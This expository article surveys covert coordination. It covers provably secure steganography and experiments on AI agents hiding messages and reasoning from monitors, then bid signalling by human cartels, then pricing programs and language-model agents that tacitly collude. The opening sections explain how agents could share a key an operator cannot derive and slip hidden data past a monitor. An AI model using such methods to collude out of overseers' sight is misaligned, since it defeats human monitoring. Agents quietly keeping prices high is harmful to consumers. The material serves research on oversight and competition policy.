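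The sender picks a text at random from the row for the enciphered message, using the probabilities in that row. A monitor without the key doesn't know which row was used and can observe only how often each text occurs. These frequencies match the column totals, which are the frequencies of innocent text. The relative entropy is therefore exactly zero, however many messages are sent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved the converse, that every perfectly secure method amounts to a coupling.

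Many couplings satisfy these conditions, and some convey much more information than others. The most efficient coupling has the lowest entropy, which means the text leaves the least doubt about which row it came from. Finding it exactly is too hard for large tables, but fast methods find couplings whose entropy is within one bit of the minimum. In tests with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and with programs that generate speech and images, the measured relative entropy was about as small as a computer's rounding errors. Three earlier methods produced relative entropies many orders of magnitude larger and generally conveyed less information per step.

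The proof requires that the sender and receiver have already shared a secret key over a secure channel and that they know the exact probability of every innocent text. Human conspirators could rarely meet these conditions. Prisoners might agree on a key before their arrest, but nobody can write down the probability that a husband will begin a letter with a remark about the weather. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, also limits perfect security to senders who know this distribution.

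Language models come much closer to the second condition. A model computes a probability for every possible next word, and ordinary software then picks one at random. Two instances with the same weights, settings and preceding text will compute the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. If a prisoner's letters suddenly read like GPT-2, the warden will be suspicious even if the hiding is perfect, because the proof only guarantees that the letters look like other GPT-2 text. An AI agent doesn't have this problem because everyone expects it to write like the model it runs on.

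However, an agent that can only write text would find the probabilities harder to use. A programmer with access to them can run the method as separate software, but the agent would have to work out its own next-word probabilities, remember a long random key and carry out the coupling as it writes. Motwani and colleagues list these among the abilities the method requires and found them limited in the models of 2024. They suggest restricting agents' access to certain tools, which could otherwise do some of this work for the agents.

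The secret key is a harder condition to meet. Instances of one model share their weights, but the operator has the weights too. If two agents derive a key only from their weights and instructions, the operator could in principle derive it by running a third copy. The agents therefore need a secret from a source the operator does not record. *A Square Root Law for Active Wardens* shows that if two partners have not agreed on a key in advance, a warden who alters messages can postpone their first successful contact indefinitely. This result does not apply to partners who already have a key.

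*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the method sometimes delivers wrong bits and becomes very slow with a vocabulary as large as a language model's. Even a flawless version would protect only the text. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* warns human users that someone could still find the steganography app on their phone. Similarly, an operator who cannot detect anything in an agent's messages may still find the program that produced them in the agent's files.

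### What models can hide when asked

The tests on language models mostly involve far cruder methods. Motwani and colleagues ran some of the first systematic tests in 2024. In one scenario, an AI agent with confidential investment information tries to pass it to a user without alerting a monitor. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did much better than earlier models. Its highest success rate at passing information secretly was 26 per cent, according to Karpov (2026), in *NEST*. Motwani and colleagues also found that models' ability to hide messages was growing faster than the ability of equally capable models to detect them.

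A year later, *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best commercial models reached up to 65 per cent accuracy with messages of up to 24 bits, and that most messages went undetected. A 24-bit message can specify one of about 17 million possibilities, enough for a date, a price or a six-digit code. The sender and receiver had to agree on a method beforehand.

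Karpov tested 34 models from six families, including Claude, GPT, Grok and DeepSeek. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, and hide a given sequence of numbers in the answer using a simple method given in the instructions. A program then decoded the answer. The table shows, for three of the best models, the percentage of answers that encoded the whole sequence correctly.

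| Digits to hide | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok Code Fast | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 37 | 24 |
| 8 | 54 | 23 | 35 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model guessing at random would get four digits right about once in 100,000 attempts, so these models could clearly follow the method. Sequences of single-digit numbers were the easiest, and Opus 4.5 hid eight of them without a mistake every time. The sequences rose in regular steps, though, so they contained less information than their length suggests. To remember 12, 15, 18, 21, for example, a model needs only the first number and the step.

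The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the question and the answer. For the three leading models whose results Karpov broke down, it missed at least 88 per cent of the answers with hidden numbers. When Opus 4.5 hid single digits, the monitor detected about one answer in 100. But it had no information about the hiding method, so it was easier to evade than the warden cryptographers usually assume. A monitor given the method could have run a decoder and looked for regular sequences.

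Karpov then gave five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a harder task. Each had to solve a problem secretly while answering an unrelated question, and could write out its working only in the hidden text. Karpov chose arithmetic, equation and maze problems that each model could solve with visible reasoning but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success only if the model got the hidden answer right and the monitor detected nothing. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops, because otherwise it might not have needed the hidden text to reason.

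The success rate was no higher than 11 per cent in any of the 18 combinations of model and problem type, and it was zero in most. When models solved the hidden problem, the monitor usually caught them. Models also did no better with hidden reasoning than with meaningless full stops. Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with full stops but not with hidden reasoning, and none the other way round. For GPT-5.4-mini, the closest case, the counts were 14 and 11.

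So these models could hide a short result they already had, but could not do their reasoning in the hidden text. A colluding agent could work around this by reasoning first and hiding only the conclusion. Karpov turned off the models' separate reasoning where possible, so they had no chance to plan. With reasoning turned on, they might hide more, but their plan could then appear in a chain of thought that an overseer can read.

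Newer models tended to hide numbers better. Averaged over all lengths, the share of numbers that Claude Opus got right rose from 43 per cent in version 4 to 55 per cent in version 4.5. The GPT-5 models, however, did worse than the older GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything and then partly did so in its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in a preliminary test and returned empty answers, so Karpov left it out of the harder test. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results should be read as a minimum for what current ones can do.

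### What models learn under training

A prompt can only draw on abilities that a model already has, but training can add new ones. *StegoBench* (2026) tested this by training models on examples of 18 known methods of hiding messages in text. The models easily learned methods that depend on individual word choices, and with the best two they got 0.2 to 3.2 per cent of the hidden bits wrong. Methods that require control over a text's structure or overall statistics were far less reliable, and training failed on several of them. Small models often did as well as large ones, so an operator cannot assume that a small model is too weak to hide messages.

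Even a low error rate adds up over a long message. If each bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 100-bit message arrives intact only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). If the chance is 0.2 per cent, the message arrives intact 82 per cent of the time. Colluders could add redundant bits to correct errors, but they would then have to hide those bits too.

In *StegoBench*, the trainers chose the method and gave the model examples to imitate. Hidden messages would be more worrying if they arose without anyone asking for them, because they helped a model score well. *Steganography in Large Language Models* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024) reported the first demonstration that training pressure can indirectly produce robust hidden collusion. Evidence from 2025 is more mixed. Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues trained openly available models to hide messages with up to 60 per cent accuracy, but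 the messages were only 4 bits long, enough to distinguish 16 possibilities. They also tried to get a small Llama model to develop a secret code through trial and error, but it failed.

Karpov summarises several attempts to train models to hide their reasoning. Fabien Roger penalised a small Qwen model for writing legible reasoning, but it did not learn to reason in cipher. Researchers at Anthropic trained and prompted models to get past a monitor, and the models mostly learned to give misleading justifications that contained no hidden message. McCarthy and colleagues got models to reason in a simple private vocabulary, but only for coin flips and arithmetic. In these experiments, models under pressure from a monitor usually found an easier method than steganography. A misleading justification requires no partner and no code, so models are likely to learn it first.

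Further training also poses a problem for the statistical approach. A monitor might look for hidden messages by comparing a model's output with that of the original model, but *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) points out that any further training changes the output, even if it doesn't teach the model to hide messages. A difference is therefore weak evidence of a hidden message, and the paper recommends activation probes instead.

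### Hidden messages that nobody asked for

There is little evidence that models hide messages on their own initiative. Motwani and colleagues found some scenarios in which leading models tried to collude, but a scenario that makes collusion attractive is a kind of prompt. Others have looked for hidden content in models' ordinary reasoning. If the exact wording carried information that the model needed, rewording the reasoning should make its answers worse. Lanham and colleagues reworded part or all of a large model's reasoning in 2023, and Roger trained Claude 3.7 on reworded reasoning in 2025. Neither found signs of a hidden code. Karpov considers both results weak evidence, and both studies examined a model's messages to itself rather than to a partner.

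Models that coordinate covertly may tend to use hints. Karpov reports that Mathew and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 tended towards dog whistles when it colluded, although it could hide about 4.6 bits when asked. In the work chats that Kaushik and colleagues studied, secret partners also found each other largely through the meaning of ordinary remarks. Cachin's measure applies to such hints in principle, but the monitor would need to know how often an innocent colleague makes the same remark in the same situation.

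Karpov also cites A. Lopez, who documented cases in 2025 of AI systems attempting steganographic communication outside the laboratory. These cases, like the codes in the censors' files, include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

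## How cartels signal through bids and prices

Companies that want to fix prices already know who their competitors are, and they usually need to tell each other very little, such as whose turn it is to win a contract or how high a price should go. But competition law forbids them to meet and agree on this, and others can study the record of their bids and prices. Each company can also gain by breaking the agreement. Some cartels have used the public record to deal with these problems.

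### A rota for sealed bids

American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment still conspired in person in the 1950s. Their conspiracy involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*. Many public buyers asked for sealed bids and gave the contract to the lowest bidder. For switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, the manufacturers agreed beforehand which company would bid lowest and which would bid higher. They rotated the low bid about every two weeks, using a table they called the "phase of the moon".

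The buyer saw several bids and a changing winner, as in honest competition. Only the companies, which had the table, could tell whether each bid followed it. Because public officials announced the bids when they opened them, the other companies knew at once if one had bid lower than the table allowed.

Economists disagree about how much the scheme earned. Customers later recovered hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, but the agreements collapsed several times as companies undercut one another. The conspiracy ended after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, complained in 1959 that it was receiving identical bids, and insiders testified to a grand jury. Vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the industry's two largest companies, were among the defendants in a Philadelphia courtroom in February 1961, as Geis relates in *White Collar Crime*, and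 seven executives went to jail.

In 1993 the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed who had communicated with whom in the switchgear, transformer and turbine conspiracies. Honest organisations usually run simple, standardised work through a few central people because that is efficient. Switchgear and transformers were fairly standardised, but their conspirators formed scattered networks, which Baker and Faulkner attributed to the need for concealment. Turbines required more information about each order, and that network was more centralised. People with more direct contacts were more likely to be convicted, probably because each contact was a potential witness.

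### Market numbers in the last three digits

Bidders in an American spectrum auction coordinated without meeting. From August 1996 to January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding on all the licences stayed open until a round passed with no new bids. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

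Bids in the FCC spectrum auctions were in whole dollars and often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions, so choosing the last three digits cost a bidder less than $1,000. Three digits carry about ten bits, enough to have identified one missile silo among 1,000 in Simmons's example. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how US West used these digits against a rival, McLeod, in a contest for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378).

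| Round | Bidder | Licence | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | US West | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | US West | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | US West | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | US West | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod had held the high bids on Waterloo and Marshalltown, both in Iowa, since round 24. US West then outbid it on both, and McLeod could tell why from the final digits of those bids. McLeod had to raise its own bids by $58,000 and $13,000 to regain the lead, and it did not bid for Rochester again. The punishment cost US West nothing because McLeod outbid it both times, although US West had risked winning two licences it had shown no interest in.

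Bidders could also use the codes to make an offer. In *United States of America v. Mercury PCS II, L.L.C* (1998), the Department of Justice alleged that Mercury was bidding against High Plains Wireless for Lubbock, Texas (market 264), while High Plains held the high bid on Amarillo (market 013). Mercury ended its Lubbock bids with 013, then began bidding for Amarillo with bids that ended in 264. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock, although it was willing to pay more, and Mercury then stopped bidding for Amarillo.

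Anyone who followed the auction could have read these codes, but only the bidders had an immediate reason to look for them. High Plains itself complained to the commission. According to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, the commission fined Mercury $50,000 for each improper signal. Mercury replied that such endings were so common that officials must have noticed them. An analyst told RCR Wireless that some bidders used three-digit endings as lucky charms, so an unusual ending did not prove that a bidder was sending a message.

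Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for retaliation. Their program flagged 559 candidates from round 40 onwards, which they checked by hand and narrowed to 37 separate bouts of signaling. Bidders used market numbers in 23 bouts and won the licence they wanted in 12 of them. They retaliated without market numbers in the other 14 and succeeded in 7 of them. The success rates were about the same, so the market numbers may have added little.

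NorthCoast, for example, was competing with NextWave for Canton, Ohio. In round 161 it suddenly bid for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held since round 56. NextWave paid another $256,000 to keep Harrisburg and gave up Canton. Many of NorthCoast's bids, including this one, ended in 011, which was only a kind of signature.

Cramton and Schwartz estimated the government's direct losses from what the licences won through signaling would otherwise have sold for. The losses were small, at $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But a threat can lower prices even if no one carries it out. Six of the 153 bidders signaled regularly, and they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum. On the two blocks of licences open to companies of every size, they paid an average of $2.52 per resident covered, while the others paid $4.34. Adjusting for differences between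 markets and for Sprint, which paid unusually high prices, narrowed the gap to $3.06 versus $4.41. The remaining gap may partly reflect skill, since bidders clever enough to signal may also have been better at finding neglected markets.

In 1998 the Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding and proposed settlements with them (*Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*, 1998). The companies neither admitted nor denied guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998). The commission also made bidders choose from a menu of fixed increases instead of typing in their own amounts, so they could no longer choose the digits freely. A choice among nine options could still carry about three bits of information. More importantly, the new rule did not prevent the kind of retaliation NorthCoast had used.

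### An offer in an opening bid

In 1999, two companies divided German mobile phone spectrum between them with even less communication. The government was auctioning ten blocks, and each new bid had to be at least 10 per cent above the last. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, recounts that Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. T-Mobil, the only other credible bidder, opened lower. Raising 18.18 million by 10 per cent gives almost exactly 20 million, the price Mannesmann had bid on the other five blocks. T-Mobil bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company winning five blocks at the same low price.

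Every bidder and official could see the bids. After the auction, when it was too late to intervene, a T-Mobil manager said that there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil had understood Mannesmann's bid as an offer. Klemperer considers most such conduct hard to challenge in court. Rules against all of it would restrict honest bidders and still miss some signals, so he prefers to change the auction's design.

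*Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) offers a more innocent explanation. In its model of the auction, rational, purely self-interested bidders divide the blocks at a low price, and no other outcome is stable in the same sense. The researchers had advised one of the bidders, which is a reason for caution, but Cramton and Schwartz describe a similar result in a simpler setting.

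Suppose two bidders compete for two identical licences, and the price of both rises together until demand falls to two. The first bidder values each licence at 60, and the rival's value per licence, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If both settle for one licence at the start, the price stays at zero and the first bidder gains 60. If the rival asks for only one licence but the first bidder insists on two, the price must rise to v before the rival gives up. The first bidder then gains 2 × (60 − v) if v is below 60 and nothing otherwise, an average of 36. More generally, a first bidder who values each licence at x gains x by settling and an average of x²/100 by insisting on two, so settling is at least as good for any x from 0 to 100.

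Dividing the licences is therefore attractive even without a signal. Mannesmann's bid may only have settled who would take which half. An observer cannot tell from the low price alone whether the bidders had an understanding or had each concluded separately that a bidding war would be unprofitable.

### Negotiations over fares that nobody could buy

Airlines had more ways to signal, all of which looked like information for customers. In the late 1980s, the large US carriers sent their fares to travel agents' reservation systems through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which they owned. An airline could attach a first ticket date, when a fare would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it would end. It could also add footnotes with codes such as "A" or "32".

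The Department of Justice, in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), alleged that the airlines used these fields to negotiate. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date in the future. Since nobody could buy a ticket at the new fare yet, the airline lost no customers by proposing it. A competitor could agree by filing the same fares with the same date, or make a counterproposal. The airlines postponed the date, sometimes for weeks, until they all agreed, and then raised their fares together. They used a shared footnote code to mark the fares that belonged to one proposal.

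Airlines could also use the same fields to mark a fare cut as punishment. In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discounts to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same low fares, with the same date and footnote code, between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta employee noted the "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Some travellers between Dallas and Chicago then paid up to $138 more for a return ticket.

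The fares were public, but the airlines' signals were much harder for outsiders to follow. The airlines had programs that sorted the changes in every market and picked out common dates and codes. Travel agents saw one market at a time, and their systems left out the footnote codes. The dates were wrong 54 per cent of the time, and in 28 per cent of cases a fare was still on sale at least fifteen days after it should have ended. This fits badly with the innocent explanation that the dates warned customers of coming changes.

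The government identified more than 50 agreements. An economist working for it estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. Investigators put the total overcharge between 1988 and 1992 at up to $1.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994). No court tested these figures, because the airlines settled without admitting guilt.

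*Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992) announced the suit and settlements with two of the airlines. The other six settled in 1994. The settlements barred the airlines from filing a fare before it went on sale and let them use last ticket dates only for advertised sales or to match a competitor. They also banned empty and duplicate footnotes and barred ATP from sending fare changes to the airlines before sending them to the reservation systems.

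After the settlement, the airlines could still respond to each other's real prices, and they still had at least one way to test a price rise. The editor of a travel magazine told the Los Angeles Times that airlines were raising fares at weekends, when few people bought tickets, and cancelling the increase by Monday if no other airline followed. The settlement had made signaling more expensive, because a weekend increase could lose a few sales, whereas announcing an increase with a future ticket date had cost nothing.

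### What keeps a bargain alive

A signal can propose a bargain, but each company will keep it only if it can't earn more by cheating. Suppose every company in a cartel earns 10 a round while they all keep to the agreed price. A company that secretly undercuts the others earns 18. Once the others find out, they cut their prices too, and everyone earns 0 from then on.

Whether collusion holds depends on how much a company values future profits. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It is lower for an impatient company and for one that may soon leave the market. Keeping to the agreement is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which equals 10/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 18 if the others discover it after one round. Collusion therefore holds if 10/(1 − δ) is at least 18, which requires δ to be at least about 0.44.

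If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, it is worth 18 + 18δ. Collusion then holds only if δ² is at least 4/9, so δ must be at least 0.67. If detection takes k rounds, δ^k must be at least 4/9, so a four-round delay requires a δ of at least 0.82. A company with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the bargain if the others could catch it after one round, but would cheat if they needed two.

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler argued that a cartel's central problem is detecting members who cheat. A company can publish the agreed price and still give its customers secret discounts. Its competitors see only that they are losing sales, which can also happen for other reasons. A cartel therefore has to monitor its own members, and it may miss a cheat or accuse an honest member.

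In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter model companies that see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand has fallen. To deter cheating, the companies must start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, even though they know that in equilibrium nobody has cheated. If they let every slump pass, cheating would be safe. The wars eventually end and collusion resumes, so a price war doesn't prove that a cartel has failed.

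To add such false alarms to the earlier example, suppose that weak demand looks like cheating in one round out of ten and that a price war never ends. Colluding without cheating is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9δ), and the lowest discount factor that supports it rises from 0.44 to 0.49. Even if nobody cheats, the cartel lasts only ten rounds on average. Temporary price wars would make false alarms less costly but cheating more tempting.

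This helps explain why the fare system and the open auction suited colluders so well. The fare system showed every competitor's move within a day, and the auction did so within a round. The footnote codes also reduced false alarms. When American cut fares to punish Delta, the codes showed other airlines that the cut was a punishment, so they had no reason to cut their own fares. Pricing programs that check competitors' prices many times a day can shorten the delay further.

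### The authority that published the discounts

The Danish competition authority once gave an industry this kind of information by accident. Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete had public list prices but gave large confidential discounts. The authority thought buyers would bargain harder if they knew what others paid, so in October 1993 it decided to collect invoices from 18 production sites in three regions and publish each site's prices for two grades of concrete. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) studied what followed in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*.

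The reported prices rose by an average of 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. Around Aarhus, Denmark, most of the increase came in a single jump of 20 to 25 per cent between April and July. The authority had published the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Prices at the four sites around the city at first varied by up to 30 per cent around their average, but by late 1995 they varied by only 2 to 4 per cent and the largest discounts had disappeared.

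In the example's terms, publication exposed within a few months cheating that might otherwise have stayed hidden much longer. The producers could not easily have arranged this themselves, because a company that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association. The authority took its figures from actual invoices. Buyers saw the same figures but could do less with them. Concrete keeps for only about two hours in a lorry, so fewer than five sites could typically serve any one customer.

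Albaek and colleagues also considered whether demand or costs could explain the rise. A capacity shortage is an unlikely cause. Concrete output grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994 as construction recovered from a recession, but it was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, the industry had produced over 50 per cent more than in 1994 while using only about 41 per cent of its production capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity. There was also no unusually strong building boom around Aarhus. Costs don't explain the rise either, because wages and energy prices hardly changed and cement became cheaper.

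The differences between regions also suggest that publication raised prices. Prices rose most in Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competitors. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where many sites had no close competitor to watch.

The evidence still has gaps. Albaek and colleagues had only seven sets of quarterly prices, with none from before January 1994 and none from regions where the authority published nothing. Prices for the reported grades rose much faster than the average price of all Danish concrete, which makes a general increase less likely. But producers may have raised the prices that the authority was publishing and given discounts on other grades. If so, publication did change their behaviour, but it cost customers less than the reported increase suggests.

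A similar result from the United States makes the Danish case more convincing. Two studies that Albaek and colleagues cite found that rail rates for grain rose after Congress required railways to disclose the terms of their grain contracts. Transparency doesn't always favour sellers, however. *Market Transparency And Competition Policy* (Møllgaard and Overgaard, 2001) reviewed the literature and concluded that information for companies generally makes collusion easier, while information that helps customers compare products can make it easier or harder.

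In December 1996, the Danish authority decided to stop publishing concrete prices. It observed that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen. By then, it was still collecting prices from the two largest producers but had already stopped showing them to anyone else.

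## Pricing programs and AI traders that coordinate without messages

The airlines left dates and footnotes in a database, and US West left market numbers in its bids. Sellers who coordinate tacitly leave no such record, because their only signal is the price customers pay. In experiments, AI programs have reached high prices this way, but economists disagree about when to call the result collusion.

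### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a Q-learning program. Q-learning is a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation. It usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random. Each seller had 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

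After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the discount factor, which was 0.95. Suppose α is 0.15, the old value is 5.00, the round's profit is 0.30 and the best value in the new situation is 5.20. The new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. If a price cut makes the competitor cut its own price, the next situation is worth less, so the values in the table gradually come to reflect the profit lost to retaliation.

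The programs could not send messages, and nobody had told them to collude. Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0 per cent if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 per cent if they earn what a single owner of both companies would. It was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program may not have discovered that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether programs punished price cuts. After one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a cut, priced almost competitively. In a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, however, programs without memory competed even less than those with memory, which suggests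 bad learning rather than collusion.

The main practical objection was that learning took too long, an average of 850,000 rounds with typical settings. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. Calvano and colleagues replied that prices began to rise much earlier, but they left the question of speed open.

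### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Competitors can therefore see a price cut far sooner than the Danish concrete producers could. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what followed.

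No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. Because adopters might also have had better managers, the researchers used the share of adopters in each station's brand to isolate the effect of the software.

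In the January 2021 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised the average station's margin by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9 per cent. Margins did not change significantly at stations without a competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38 per cent, if both adopted, but did not change if only one did. The 38 per cent estimate was 28 per cent in an earlier version, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

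If the software had only improved forecasts of demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins also took about a year to start rising after both stations had adopted it. By then, the stations had become more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. This pattern is consistent with programs learning that undercutting is unprofitable. But the researchers could not see the software, so they can't rule out that a programmer wrote the matching rule. Assad and colleagues also cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which competing algorithms raise prices without collusion.

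### Language models and the fear of price wars

A language model needs no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written. The agents could not exchange messages, and their prompts did not reveal that the competitor was a program.

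All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. One prompt, here called the profit prompt, added that they should not do anything to undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt reminded them that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With 21 runs each, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds for the undercutting prompt and for two later tests.

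| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt favouring early profits | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 | 100% |

A preference for early profits amounts to a lower discount factor, which should weaken collusion. This preference barely changed the agents' prices, and they mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

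To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore influenced the agents, although the swap also erased whatever else they had written.

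The evidence of punishment is weaker. With the profit prompt, a competitor's 10-cent price cut was followed by an average cut of about 1 cent in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but a response this small would hardly deter a seller who understood it.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the test to four sellers and to models from different companies, again without messages. The prompt asked for maximum long-run profit and did not mention competitors' strategies. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible and ran every market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent for DeepSeek's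 model. GPT-5 nano had no gain, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while those that included Claude were less so. Gemini opened with the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude priced slightly below it and earned more. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five.

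*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with optimised prompts kept prices more stable and shared profits more evenly, and that this behaviour carried over to new markets. The optimised prompts advised agents to keep relative discounts steady and avoid ties. An operator who tunes prompts for profit might therefore end up with such instructions without seeking them.

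### Traders and bidders

Traders with private information can profit by holding back, because heavy buying raises the price and reveals what they know. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed speculators were AI programs. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, identifies the programs as Q-learners, so they had no prompts. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

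Dou and colleagues trace these profits to two mechanisms. In some markets, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish others when the price moved suspiciously, much like the companies in Green and Porter's model. The other mechanism is over-pruning, a learning bias in which programs discard strategies too readily. Programs that have wrongly given up on aggressive trading may all trade cautiously even if none would punish a competitor.

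Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that colluding means having a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. This fairly describes ordinary usage and much of the law, but it is an objection to the word and doesn't bear on the simulated profits.

The wording of instructions can greatly change how AI agents bid in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, and the agents could not exchange messages. In 12 runs with a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value. In 12 runs with a reminder that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.6 per cent, almost the competitive result.

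*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used a market where AI agents bought and sold metals. The researchers compared GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let sellers message each other in only some trials. Sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers using the same one.

### Collusion, wording or bad pricing

The auction result supports the view that these experiments partly measure the effect of the prompt. Fish and colleagues reply that this is itself a problem, because an honest merchant could choose the harmful wording by accident. In the pricing game, wording explains much of the size of the markup, but both prompts produced prices well above the competitive level.

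Poor optimisation is a better explanation for GPT-5 nano's results than for GPT-4's. GPT-5 nano charged more than a monopolist would and gained nothing by it. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models as the only seller in a market, and only GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs. GPT-4 could therefore find a profitable price, at least when it had no competitor.

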